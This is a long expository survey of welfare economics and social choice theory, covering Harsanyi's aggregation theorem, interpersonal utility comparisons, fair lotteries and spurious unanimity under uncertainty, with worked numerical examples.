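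Arrow's independence condition was meant to prevent preferences about other outcomes from affecting how we rank two outcomes. Peitler and Schlag argue that the condition goes too far, using an example by David Pearce. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. A fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure, and under x she dies in terror. If we know only that four children prefer x and one prefers y, we may well choose x. To see how much is at stake for each child, we need to consider other outcomes, such as one in which one of the first four children dies instead, which would matter far more to that child than an extra toy.

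Peitler and Schlag prove that there are two ways to relax Arrow's framework just enough to get a rule. Both assume strong Pareto, anonymity and a social ranking that follows the standard theory of choice under risk, and both lead to relative utilitarianism. One keeps independence but lets the ranking of two options depend on which others are available, and sets each person's range by the available options. The other sets it by all the options possible in the setting, available or not. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had already reached the second rule from different assumptions in 1999.

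If x and y are the only options available, the rule based on available options gives each of the first four children 1 for x and 0 for y, so x wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. Under the rule based on all possible options, y wins and she lives, because each of the other children could also have died and the loss of one toy is tiny on that scale. That is a strong reason to prefer the wider range, but someone then has to decide which possibilities to include. Adding a far worse fate for Cal shrinks the difference that R makes to him, just as adding S did, and people's rankings of Q and R do not determine which fates to include.

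### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, explain what these approaches have in common. They call utilities comparable when a single unit can measure all of them. In their simplest example, everyone's utility is the amount of one good they have plus some function of a second good. A rise of t in anyone's utility is then worth t more units of the first good to that person. The unit can be any systematic way of changing outcomes that raises each person's utility by the same amount every time, whether or not it involves a physical good. If such a unit exists, a planner who uses only the comparisons it makes possible, and who otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add up the utilities.

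This fills a gap in the earlier theorems, which assumed gains and losses were comparable without specifying how. Caradonna and Raines also show that relative utilitarianism, the Nash product and the sum Harsanyi derived from preferences over risk are all sums of this kind and differ only in the unit. The Nash product qualifies because multiplying gains gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. For a sufficiently varied set of preferences, the only other possibilities are simple combinations of the three.

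A common unit makes the addition well defined but doesn't establish that a unit matters equally to everyone. If everyone's preferences fitted the simplest example, money could serve as the unit, and the sum would count every dollar equally, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. Caradonna and Raines do not claim to measure how happy anyone is. They accept that when several units fit the same preferences, as they often do, choosing one takes "additional economic or normative considerations". The choice can change how Q and R are ranked. R has the higher plain sum of the original numbers, but Q ranks higher under both the Nash product and relative utilitarianism.

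### Asking people how to weigh one another

People's own moral views are another possible source of weights. Many people care how others fare, so a rich woman may vote for higher taxes on herself. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, asks whether society should count her as better off when the taxes go up. He starts from a principle he calls individual sovereignty, which says that when a choice affects only one person's life, society should rank the options as that person does. He also assumes that society's preferences follow the standard theory of choice under risk, and that what each person wants for himself is separate from what he wants for others. Mori proves that social utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities from their own lives, and that their concern for others can influence only the weights.

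To find the weights, Mori assumes that each person cares about everyone to some degree and respects what each wants for their own life. Each person's preferences then imply a rate of exchange between any two people's utilities. Society's rate for each pair is the geometric mean of everyone's rates for that pair, which for three people is the cube root of their product. Nobody has to compare people's welfare beforehand. If someone multiplies Cal's utilities by ten, everyone's weight on them falls to a tenth, and the ranking stays the same.

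Suppose Ann counts a unit of her own utility nine times as much as a unit of Ben's or Cal's, and Ben counts his own nine times as much as Ann's or Cal's. Cal is generous and counts each of theirs five times as much as his own. Ann, Ben and Cal therefore value Ann's utility at 9, 1 and 5 times Cal's, respectively. The cube root of the product of these rates is about 3.6, so society counts Ann's utility 3.6 times as much as Cal's, and does the same for Ben's. If Ann had counted herself and Cal equally, her weight would have been only 1.7 times Cal's. This method gives people more weight the more selfish they are, which is an odd way to decide whose welfare matters more.

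The same three people can also agree on a change that the rule rejects. Suppose it gives Ann and Ben 1 unit each and takes 8 from Cal. Ann and Ben each count the gains as 9 + 1 = 10, and Cal counts them as 5 + 5 = 10. All three support the change because 10 is more than the loss of 8. At society's weights the gains are worth only about 7.1, so the rule ranks the change as worse. Mori openly gives up the Pareto principle, pointing out that many writers find it less compelling when people have preferences about one another's lives.

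## Does Harsanyi's theorem derive a sum of welfare from unanimity?

Harsanyi's theorem is the strongest argument that unanimity can settle a conflict of interest. It relies on the Pareto principle to reach a weighted sum, without first assuming that anyone can compare one person's gain with another's. Mori also reaches a weighted sum, but he gives up the Pareto principle to do so.

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same illness, and there is only one dose of the drug that treats it. The whole dose would cure one of them and leave the other untreated, while half a dose would give each some relief. The last row of the table gives each person's expected, or average, utility.

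| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X: Ann gets the whole dose | 10 | 0 |
| Y: Ben gets the whole dose | 0 | 10 |
| Z: each gets half | 4 | 4 |
| A fair coin toss between X and Y | 5 | 5 |

Pareto does not rank X, Y and Z against one another, because every choice between them involves a conflict. But Ann and Ben both prefer the toss to Z, since 5 is more than 4. Ex ante Pareto, which applies the principle to risky prospects, therefore ranks the toss above Z. (They know the odds but not how the coin will land, and whoever was going to lose would stop agreeing if he or she knew.)

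Now suppose the social ranking also follows expected utility theory, so that the social value of the toss is the average of the values of X and Y. X and Y are equally good by anonymity, so if that average is higher than the value of Z, both are better than Z. It is therefore better to give Ann the whole dose than to share it, even if nobody tosses a coin and Ben objects.

Ann and Ben agreed only that the toss is better than Z. The conclusion about X and Y came from applying expected utility theory to society. Under that theory, a gamble cannot be better than every one of its possible results.

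### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a general result of this kind. Mongin (1994) counts it as one of three main arguments that Harsanyi gave for utilitarianism, another being his thought experiment about an impartial observer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think moral philosophers have neglected the theorem because most presentations need unfamiliar mathematics. They give a simpler proof from three premises:

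- Each person's ranking of prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The social ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms.
- Strong Pareto holds for prospects as well as for certain outcomes.

It follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every weight positive. In his 1955 version, Harsanyi assumed only that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is, which allows zero or negative weights.

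The theory has four axioms. The first two are that any two prospects are comparable and that the ranking is transitive. Independence requires that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we mix the same chance of a third prospect into both. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

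We can construct utilities from a ranking that obeys these axioms. Ann's utility of 4 for half a dose means that half a dose is exactly as good for her as a 40 per cent chance of the whole dose and a 60 per cent chance of none.

For two people, Ann and Ben, the proof has three steps. Let each person's utility run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Let social value be 0 when both get their worst outcome and 1 when both get their best. We want the social value of an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Ben utility b.

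1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Ben b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Ben b. Ann has an even chance of a in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of b. They are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good.
2. Apply expected utility theory to the social ranking. The value of the first toss is half of V(a, b), because tails adds nothing. The value of the second is half of V(a, 0) plus half of V(0, b). The tosses are equally good, so V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
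3. Keep Ben at 0. For Ann, getting a for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Ben is indifferent, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good for society. V(a, 0) is therefore a times V(1, 0). Call V(1, 0) Ann's weight, w₁. In the same way, V(0, b) is b times Ben's weight, w₂.

Together, these give V(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b. Ex ante Pareto lets us swap a toss in which people win together for one in which they win separately, and expected utility theory then requires us to add the separate results.

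In the drug example, dividing the utilities by ten gives X a value of w₁, Y a value of w₂ and Z a value of 0.4. The weights add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and at least one of X and Y is better than Z. If Ann's weight is 0.7, X is worth 0.7 and Y only 0.3, so Z is better than Y. Anonymity makes both weights 0.5.

This proof refers to an outcome in which both people are cured, although there is only one dose. Michael Resnik noticed in 1983 that Harsanyi had relied on recombining people's outcomes in this way without saying so. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethics can consider cases that are merely logically possible. Other proofs of the theorem avoid this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. Karni and Weymark (2024) note that the weights are unique if people's utilities can vary independently.

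*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives an example in which Cal's utility is always twice the sum of Ann's and Ben's. Weights of 1, 1 and 0.5 on Ann, Ben and Cal then give the same ranking as weights of 4, 4 and −1. The negative weight does not mean that society wants Cal to do badly, since nobody can harm him without harming Ann or Ben.

### Which premise decides the conflict?

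We can see what each premise contributes by dropping one at a time. Suppose the numbers in the drug example measure welfare on a common scale. The three rules below all satisfy anonymity, and they satisfy strong Pareto when there is no risk.

| Rule | X or Y | Z | Toss | Premise it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 10 | 8 | 10 | None |
| Leximin applied to expected utilities (lowest one) | 0 | 4 | 5 | Expected utility theory for society |
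| Expected sum of square roots | 3.16 | 4 | 3.16 | Ex ante Pareto |

The second rule ranks the toss above Z, as Ann and Ben do, yet it ranks Z above both X and Y. A planner who follows it will toss the coin and then, however it lands, wish she had shared the dose. The third rule, which is prioritarian, avoids this regret, but it ranks Z above the toss although Ann and Ben would both choose the toss.

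Unanimity about prospects therefore excludes the third rule but not the second. To exclude the second, we also need expected utility theory for society, which is defended on grounds other than agreement. One defence is that if every possible result of a policy is worse than Z, it is hard to see how the policy itself could be better than Z. Harsanyi thought that people choosing for a society should meet the same standards of rationality as people choosing for themselves. In the title of a 1975 reply to Sen, he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality".

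*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that violates ex ante Pareto only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. A bigger limitation is that Harsanyi's theorem applies only to risk, where the probabilities are given. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that it does not extend to uncertainty, where people may assign different probabilities.

### How much does each person count?

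The theorem does not determine the weights, and without them it often cannot settle a conflict. For example, Ann gains 5 and Cal loses 2 in the move from policy Q to policy R. R is better if Cal's weight is less than two and a half times Ann's, and worse if it is more.

The formula also excludes no ranking of P, Q and R that strong Pareto permits. In their proof of the theorem, Peitler and Schlag point out that a weighted sum can represent any ranking that obeys expected utility theory if people's preferences are diverse enough and weights can be negative. The utilities for P, Q and R are diverse enough. Requiring positive weights excludes only the rankings that place P equal to or above Q, which strong Pareto already excludes.

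The formula is more restrictive when we use the same weights for many choices. According to *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, the most controversial consequence is that giving a million similar people a $5 mosquito net each is a million times as good as giving a net to one of them. Many people would like to give each additional beneficiary less weight than the last, but the theorem does not allow this, so the interests of a large enough group can outweigh everything else.

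Using anonymity to fix the weights requires comparing how well off different people are. Anyone who combines it with the theorem's premises must also hold that the same attitude to risks to welfare is right for everyone, a result that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find incredible. To see why, suppose Ben's utility equals his welfare, but Ann should be more cautious, so her utility is the square root of her welfare. By anonymity, giving Ann a welfare of 1 and Ben 0 is as good as the reverse, so their weights must be equal. But giving Ann 4 and Ben 0 is also as good as the reverse, so 2 times Ann's weight must equal 4 times Ben's, which contradicts the equal weights.

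Unless we can compare utilities between people, we cannot say whether two people's weights are equal. Mononen explains in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that within expected utility theory, we cannot separate a person's weight from the scale of her utilities. If we double Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the ranking of options stays the same. We could choose the scales so that every weight is 1, but this would not show that everyone counts equally.

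Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem can supply the missing comparisons. Richard Jeffrey thought it could, because we can combine a social ranking we judge to be fair with the individual rankings to work out how one person's utility compares with another's. Broome objected in 1987 that the theorem assumes such comparisons are possible. In *Weighing Goods* he added that moral judgements help give these comparisons their meaning, so that when we decide a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we are also deciding that it is the greater benefit.

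Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that the theorem neither assumes nor implies interpersonal comparisons of welfare. He treats the weights as constants with units of their own, like prices. A grocer who has a price per kilo of apples and a price per litre of milk can add up the value of three kilos and two litres without deciding whether a kilo is more than a litre. Similarly, Ann's weight converts units of her welfare into units of social value, and Ben's weight converts units of his.

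Nebel's account is more plausible than Broome's, which rules out some ordinary moral views by definition. A prioritarian may think that a small benefit to Cal counts for more than a larger one to Ann because Cal is worse off. On Broome's account, a benefit is greater whenever it counts for more, so she contradicts herself. On Nebel's account she does not, but the theorem then does not determine which weights she should use. Her weights must be consistent, and many different sets are. Harsanyi compared the planner's position to that of a rational person who must act as if he assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when he has too little evidence to do so objectively. The planner must likewise act as if she had compared people.

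### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi's utilities come from attitudes to risk, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare. Sen argued that Harsanyi had not connected the two. He wrote that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. The economist John Weymark later developed the objection.

Suppose that 10, 4 and 0 in the drug example measure welfare, and that Ann and Ben are both cautious, so that each person's utility is the square root of his or her welfare. Half a dose then has a utility of 2, while an even chance of a cure has an expected utility of about 1.58, so both prefer half a dose to the toss. With equal weights, the sum of utilities is 4 for Z and about 3.16 for X, so Z is better, even though X has the larger total of welfare (10 compared with 8). All of Harsanyi's premises hold, but the social ranking gives priority to the worse off.

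This is the same formula as the third rule in the earlier table. It conflicted with Ann and Ben's agreement there because they were willing to gamble, but it matches their agreement here because they are cautious. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk put it, the theorem links the right attitude to risk in one life with the right attitude to inequality between lives. The premises lead to a sum of welfare if people should be neutral about risks to their welfare, and to priority for the worse off if people should be cautious.

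Weymark adds that whether we describe society's ranking as a sum of utilities may depend only on which numbers we use to represent people's preferences. If we square everyone's utilities in the original table, 10, 4 and 0 become 100, 16 and 0. The new numbers represent the same preferences between outcomes without risk, and society would rank those outcomes as before if we added up their square roots. We need some other reason to say that one set of numbers measures welfare.

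Sen did not persuade Harsanyi. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's complaint that Sen wanted people to act as utilitarians while using words that hid the fact, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Harsanyi was right that changing the labels does not change the ranking. If Ann and Ben would both choose the toss, his premises and anonymity put X above Z whatever we call the numbers. But as Sen argued, this ranking does not show that X contains more welfare.

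Greaves accepts that Harsanyi proved at most a weighted sum, but she defends him on the measurement of welfare. Sen assumed that people already had a definite idea of how large one gain in welfare is relative to another. Greaves suspects that they did not, and that words like "well-being" did not pick out a single quantity before decision theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her idea with boxes. We may agree on which of two boxes is bigger without knowing what "twice the size" means, because it could refer to side length, face area or volume. If welfare is like that, Harsanyi chose a reasonable measure and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that measure, so Greaves thinks the dispute with Sen is only about words.

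Her reply is more convincing because the other ways to measure welfare make assumptions of their own, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show:

- The time trade-off method asks how many years in a poor state are as good as one year in a good state. It assumes that a person's welfare adds up over time.
- The person trade-off method asks how many people we would have to help in one way to match helping someone in another way. It assumes that welfare adds up across people, which Harsanyi was trying to prove.
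- Another method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. It assumes that welfare is pleasure and that every noticeable step is equal.

The most general alternative is to rank changes directly. If moving from no drug to half a dose improves Ann's life as much as moving from half a dose to a cure, then half a dose is halfway up her scale. Ann may judge the two improvements equal and still refuse to risk the half dose for a slightly better than even chance of a cure. Anyone who sees her as cautious is using a measure of welfare that does not come from risk. Greaves's reply requires us to say that the word "welfare" fits this measure no better than it fits Harsanyi's, which makes it true by definition that nobody is cautious about welfare.

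One could instead argue that people should be neutral about such risks, a view Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that a life with moderate welfare is just as good for someone as an even chance of a life with twice as much or a life with none, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support for it. If the premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, neutrality seems the natural choice because it is symmetrical. But everyone could also share a moderate degree of caution.

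Fleurbaey and Mongin take up Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility. They imagine an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare, measured in a way that does not depend on attitudes to risk. They assume each person prefers outcomes that give her more of this welfare. They also assume the observer can extend her ranking to lotteries while obeying expected utility theory and remaining indifferent whenever everyone else is.

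Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the observer herself, so her ranking by total welfare is also a ranking by a weighted sum of risk-based utilities. As a utilitarian, she thinks that moving a unit of welfare from Ben to Ann makes no difference, whether Ann has 3 units or 8. Ann's fourth and ninth units must each make up for the same loss to Ben, so they add the same amount to Ann's risk-based utility. Risk-based utility therefore rises linearly with welfare, and every other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

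The argument assumes that the observer can extend her ranking. She cannot do so if Ann and Ben are cautious. She ranks X and Y above Z, so by expected utility theory she must rank the toss above Z, although Ann and Ben both prefer Z to the toss. Fleurbaey and Mongin think Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption, and they know of no other utilitarian who would.

But a prioritarian can use the same argument. Suppose an observer ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of welfare and can extend this ranking to lotteries. The same reasoning shows that risk-based utility measures the square root of welfare, and that everyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must be some kind of prioritarian. How cautious people are determines which observer can extend her ranking. Fleurbaey and Mongin set out only to answer the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, and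 they do answer it.

### Can a fair lottery be better than its results?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that decided the drug example. Suppose the dose is indivisible, so the only options are to give it to Ann or to toss a coin. If X and Y are equally good, expected utility theory implies that the toss is just as good as X. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) uses a similar case, in which two patients have equal claims to one donated kidney.

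If Diamond is right, a gamble can be better than each of its possible results. The toss can then be better than Z even though X and Y are both worse than Z, so we can no longer infer anything about X and Y from Ann and Ben's agreement about the toss.

Courts and governments have often thought lotteries fair. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force some of the passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote the judge at his trial, who held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, both because the people in the boat had equal rights and because a lottery guards against partiality. Only the first reason supports Diamond, since Harsanyi could accept the second on the ground that less partiality leads to better outcomes.

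Harsanyi's supporters can ask why we should toss the coin only once. If a toss is better than simply giving Ann the dose, it seems we should toss again after she wins, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that once Ann has won a fair toss, she and Ben no longer have equal claims. People normally treat lotteries this way, but it requires the planner to consider what might have happened.

They give an example with one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to divide between Ann and Ben. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, the first unit of money adds 2 and the second adds 1. A planner who wants the largest product of expected utilities will toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose Ann wins. If the planner now recalculates the product, keeping to the plan gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving Ben all the money gives 10 × 3 = 30, so she would break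 her promise to Ann. To keep it, she has to change the formula after the toss and give Ann's utility more weight, because Ann would have done badly if the coin had landed the other way.

Harsanyi also asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Ann and Ben have already had their chances in life, so perhaps they do not need another toss. Epstein and Segal agree that an earlier natural lottery can make a new one unnecessary, and that another toss might even make things worse. But they do not say when the relevant history begins, and anyone who shares their view must decide that before judging whether Ben is entitled to a toss.

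They also prove an alternative to Harsanyi's theorem. They keep strong Pareto and continuity but replace independence for society with two other conditions. One is weaker than independence: if two prospects are equally good, a lottery with a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as one with the chances reversed. The other contradicts independence: if two prospects are equally good but people disagree about which they prefer, an even chance of each is better than either. The social ranking must then follow a quadratic function of expected utilities. For two people, with utilities on a common scale that has a meaningful zero, one such function is

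V = k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where k is between 0 and 1. If k were 1, V would be the square of the sum and would give the same ranking as the sum. With k at 0.4, the toss scores 70, Z scores 44.8, and X and Y score 40 each. This ranking respects Ann and Ben's agreement about the toss, treats them alike, and still puts sharing the dose above giving it all to one of them.

Broome instead replies to Diamond that if fairness matters, we should include it in our descriptions of the outcomes. "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Ann gets the dose because the doctor picked her", and it may be better. The toss can be better than simply picking Ann without being better than its own results, so preferring it does not violate expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Diamond's case calls for careful descriptions, but point out that this does not yet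 tell us how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether we can do so without contradiction.

Even if the redescription succeeds, it weakens the argument about the drug. Ann and Ben's agreement now shows only that giving one of them the dose after a fair toss is better than sharing it, not that a planner may skip the toss and give the dose to Ann. That conclusion requires assuming that the fairness of the toss adds nothing, which Diamond denies. The redescription also creates a problem for the proof, which freely recombines outcomes into new gambles, because we cannot put "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" into a plan that gives her the dose for certain.

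Bradley and Stefánsson look for a theory that fits Diamond's view and can still add up what is good for each person. They suggest that a chance can be valuable in itself, so that an even chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If an even chance of the drug is worth 6 to each person instead of 5, the toss totals 12 and X totals 10, so a planner who adds up people's prospects will prefer the toss. But she cannot use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding, because people who value chances in this way do not obey expected utility theory, which the third step of his proof requires.

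## Does agreement under uncertainty count once everyone is fully informed?

Ann and Ben would not have agreed to toss a coin for the drug if they had known how the coin would land, but they did agree about the odds. When people disagree about the odds too, they can all favour a policy that none of them would support if they held the others' beliefs.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose between x and y without knowing which of two states the world is in. Alice gives state 1 a probability of 0.2, and Bob gives it 0.7.

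| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility on own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, x | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Alice, y | 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Bob, x | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob, y | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |

Alice's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 for x and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.0 for y. Bob's expected utility is also higher for y, so ex ante Pareto ranks y above x.

If they learn that the world is in state 1, Alice will switch to x, which gives her 10 instead of 1, and Bob will stay with y. If they learn that it is in state 2, Alice will stay with y and Bob will switch to x. So they disagree in either state. They would also stop agreeing on y if they merely agreed on the odds, because Alice prefers y only when she thinks the probability of state 1 is below a quarter, and Bob only when he thinks it is above a half. If Alice held Bob's beliefs, she would prefer x, because she would expect 7.9 from x and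 2.5 from y. If Bob held Alice's beliefs, he would also prefer x, because he would expect 7.6 from x and 3.4 from y.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In the full version of his bridge example, the people of a small, poor country all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. One group expects an influx of the neighbour's goods and people to end the old way of life, and would welcome that. Everyone else loves the old way of life and expects the bridge only to make life a little easier, because they think the country is too small to attract much attention. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds voting rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view.

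Mongin argues that an observer who judges the bridge to be better needs a reason, not just a preference. If the observer may rely only on the people of the country, the reasons have to be theirs. But their reasons conflict, and unanimity does not provide a principle for choosing between them. The observer can still judge the bridge to be better, but only by siding with one group.

The unanimous informed choice principle avoids these cases by requiring full information. Once Alice and Bob know the state, they no longer agree on y, so the principle does not apply. Pooling what they know might be enough to end the agreement. Metschl cites Robert Aumann's theorem that if people started with the same probabilities and all know one another's current ones, their current probabilities must be the same. But Alice and Bob may have started with different probabilities.

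Mongin thinks that spurious unanimity can survive full information. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people more comfortable. The cynics welcome the end of the old way of life but dislike the greater comfort of the poor, because the poor may then demand more political power. The sentimentalists feel the opposite way about both effects. Each group thinks the good outweighs the bad, so everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin still gives their agreement no weight. This is harder to accept, because when Ann swaps a loaf for Ben's apple, she wants fruit and he wants bread, and their opposite reasons don't make the swap any worse. If the bridge makes each person's life go better, it doesn't matter that it does so in different ways. Mongin's objection is stronger when the two groups are judging what is good for the country, because then at least one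 of them is mistaken.

### Can society respect everyone's preferences?

Spurious unanimity also makes it hard to construct a social ranking. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, studied societies whose members have different beliefs and different tastes. They assumed that society forms its own probabilities and utilities and maximises expected utility, as each member does. To satisfy weak Pareto, society must then adopt either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

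Averaging Alice and Bob's probabilities and utilities does not solve the problem. Their average probability for state 1 is 0.45. Their average utility from x is 6 in both states, and their average utility from y is 5 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. A planner who uses these averages expects 6 from x and 4.45 from y, so she chooses x although Alice and Bob both prefer y.

One response is to limit the Pareto principle. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that it should apply only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter to the choice. In their example, two gentlemen fight a duel, and each is 90 per cent sure that he will win. Isaac Levi would count a person's preference only if the person would still hold it using everyone else's probabilities. Neither proposal would count Alice and Bob's agreement on y.

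Agreeing on the probabilities is not always enough. Mongin and Pivato (2016) show this in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* with an example about private information. Two people have the same tastes. Option f gives each of them 1 if event 1 or event 3 has happened, and option g gives each of them 1 if event 2 has happened. They start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for the three events. One then privately learns that event 3 has not happened, and the other that event 1 has not. Each now gives event 2 a probability of about 0.04 and strongly prefers f. They agree about everything relevant to the choice, yet their combined information implies that event 2 has happened and that g is better for both.

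In this case, full information replaces a mistaken agreement with a correct one. That counts in favour of the unanimous informed choice principle, which would rank g above f, whereas Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's version of Pareto does the reverse.

Mongin concluded that an observer needs to know people's reasons as well as their preferences. Jean Baccelli's *Spurious unanimity revisited* (2026, accepted by the *Journal of Philosophy*) suggests that this may be an overreaction, because preferences may be enough if the observer looks beyond the pair of options being compared. Arrow's independence condition forbids this. For example, an observer who saw how Alice and Bob rank other bets could work out their probabilities and discover that they agree on y only because they disagree about the state. This is a simpler diagnosis than Mongin's, but accepting it means giving up the idea that y is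 better than x whenever everyone prefers it.

Other recent theorems concern people who are unsure of the probabilities themselves. In Kensei Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, each person considers many probability distributions and finds some more plausible than others. A person ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on every distribution, but they may overlook a shortfall, and the less plausible the distribution, the larger the shortfall they may overlook. Nakamura also assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that only that person cares about. He proves that a planner who satisfies Pareto must then give somebody's preferences no weight, unless at least one distribution is among the most plausible for everyone. For example, if Ann finds a 50 per cent chance of a flood most plausible,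 Ben finds 51 per cent most plausible, and their views are otherwise nearly the same, the planner must still ignore the preferences of one of them.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find spurious unanimity even among people with identical beliefs. In one example, two politicians both think the probability of state A could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Keeping the present policy gives each of them zero. A reform gives the first politician 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the second −70 in state A and 30 in state B. The first expects 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and the second expects 10 if it is 0.2, so neither will call the present policy at least as good as the reform. If society has to respect this shared refusal, it cannot call the present policy at least as good either, even though the reform lowers total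 welfare by 40 in both states.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that if a society always respects shared refusals to judge, it must ignore some people's tastes, unless everyone holds the same precise probability distribution. They therefore propose respecting a refusal only when people agree about which of the relevant outcomes are better. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026), they consider people who know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes. In that case, society can respect every shared refusal without ignoring anybody. So the impossibility comes from doubt about the facts, not simply from people withholding judgement.

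### Adam and Bill

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) question ex ante Pareto in a case where everyone accepts the same odds. Adam and Bill are ten years old and will soon go blind without treatment. Teresa, a stranger, can make only one medicine, which she will give to both. The safe medicine leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment. The risky medicine preserves one boy's excellent sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, and each boy has an even chance of either outcome. The table adds a third medicine that is certain to favour Adam.

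| | State 1: Adam, Bill | State 2: Adam, Bill | Expected utility: Adam, Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe medicine | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825, 0.825 |
| Medicine favouring Adam | 1, 0.65 | 1, 0.65 | 1, 0.65 |

The utilities represent what an ideally rational guardian who considered only that boy's interests would prefer for each boy. Because 0.825 is more than 0.8, both guardians would choose the risky medicine, so ex ante Pareto ranks it first.

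Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Teresa should choose the safe medicine:

1. If Teresa knew that the world was in state 1, she would be choosing between 0.8 for each boy and 1 for Adam with 0.65 for Bill. She cares enough about the worse off to prefer 0.8 for each.
2. If she knew that it was in state 2, the boys would change places and she would again prefer 0.8 for each.
3. She therefore knows now that she would prefer the safe medicine whatever she learned.
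4. A person who knows that she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should rank them that way already.
5. So Teresa should rank the safe medicine above the risky one.

The fourth step is the first part of what Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the principle of full information. The second part covers cases in which Teresa would be indifferent in some states. Suppose a medicine gives Adam 1 and Bill 0.65 in state 1, but gives each of them 0.8 in state 2. If she knew the state, she would prefer the safe medicine in state 1 and be indifferent in state 2, so the safe medicine is the only one she can be sure she would not reject. Under the third part, if she would be indifferent in every state, she should be indifferent now.

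Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use the medicine that favours Adam to explain why the guardians' agreement should not move Teresa. If the guardians did not know which boy it favoured, they would both approve of it, just as they approve of the risky medicine. But Teresa knows, and she could not justify the choice to Bill by saying that his guardian approved, since the guardian did so only out of ignorance. If she did not know either but could easily find out, she should find out, and if she did not, the guardian's approval would be no better a justification. In the original case she cannot find out which boy will lose, but she can infer that fully informed guardians would disagree and that she would side with the one who wanted the safe medicine.

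The principle of full information does not refute ex ante Pareto on its own. The argument's first two steps assume that Teresa is an egalitarian, who wants to reduce inequality, though it works equally well if she is a prioritarian. A utilitarian would deny both steps. In either state, total welfare is 1.65 with the risky medicine and 1.6 with the safe one, so a fully informed utilitarian would always choose the risky one, as ex ante Pareto recommends. The argument can therefore persuade only people who already think that Bill's loss outweighs Adam's larger gain.

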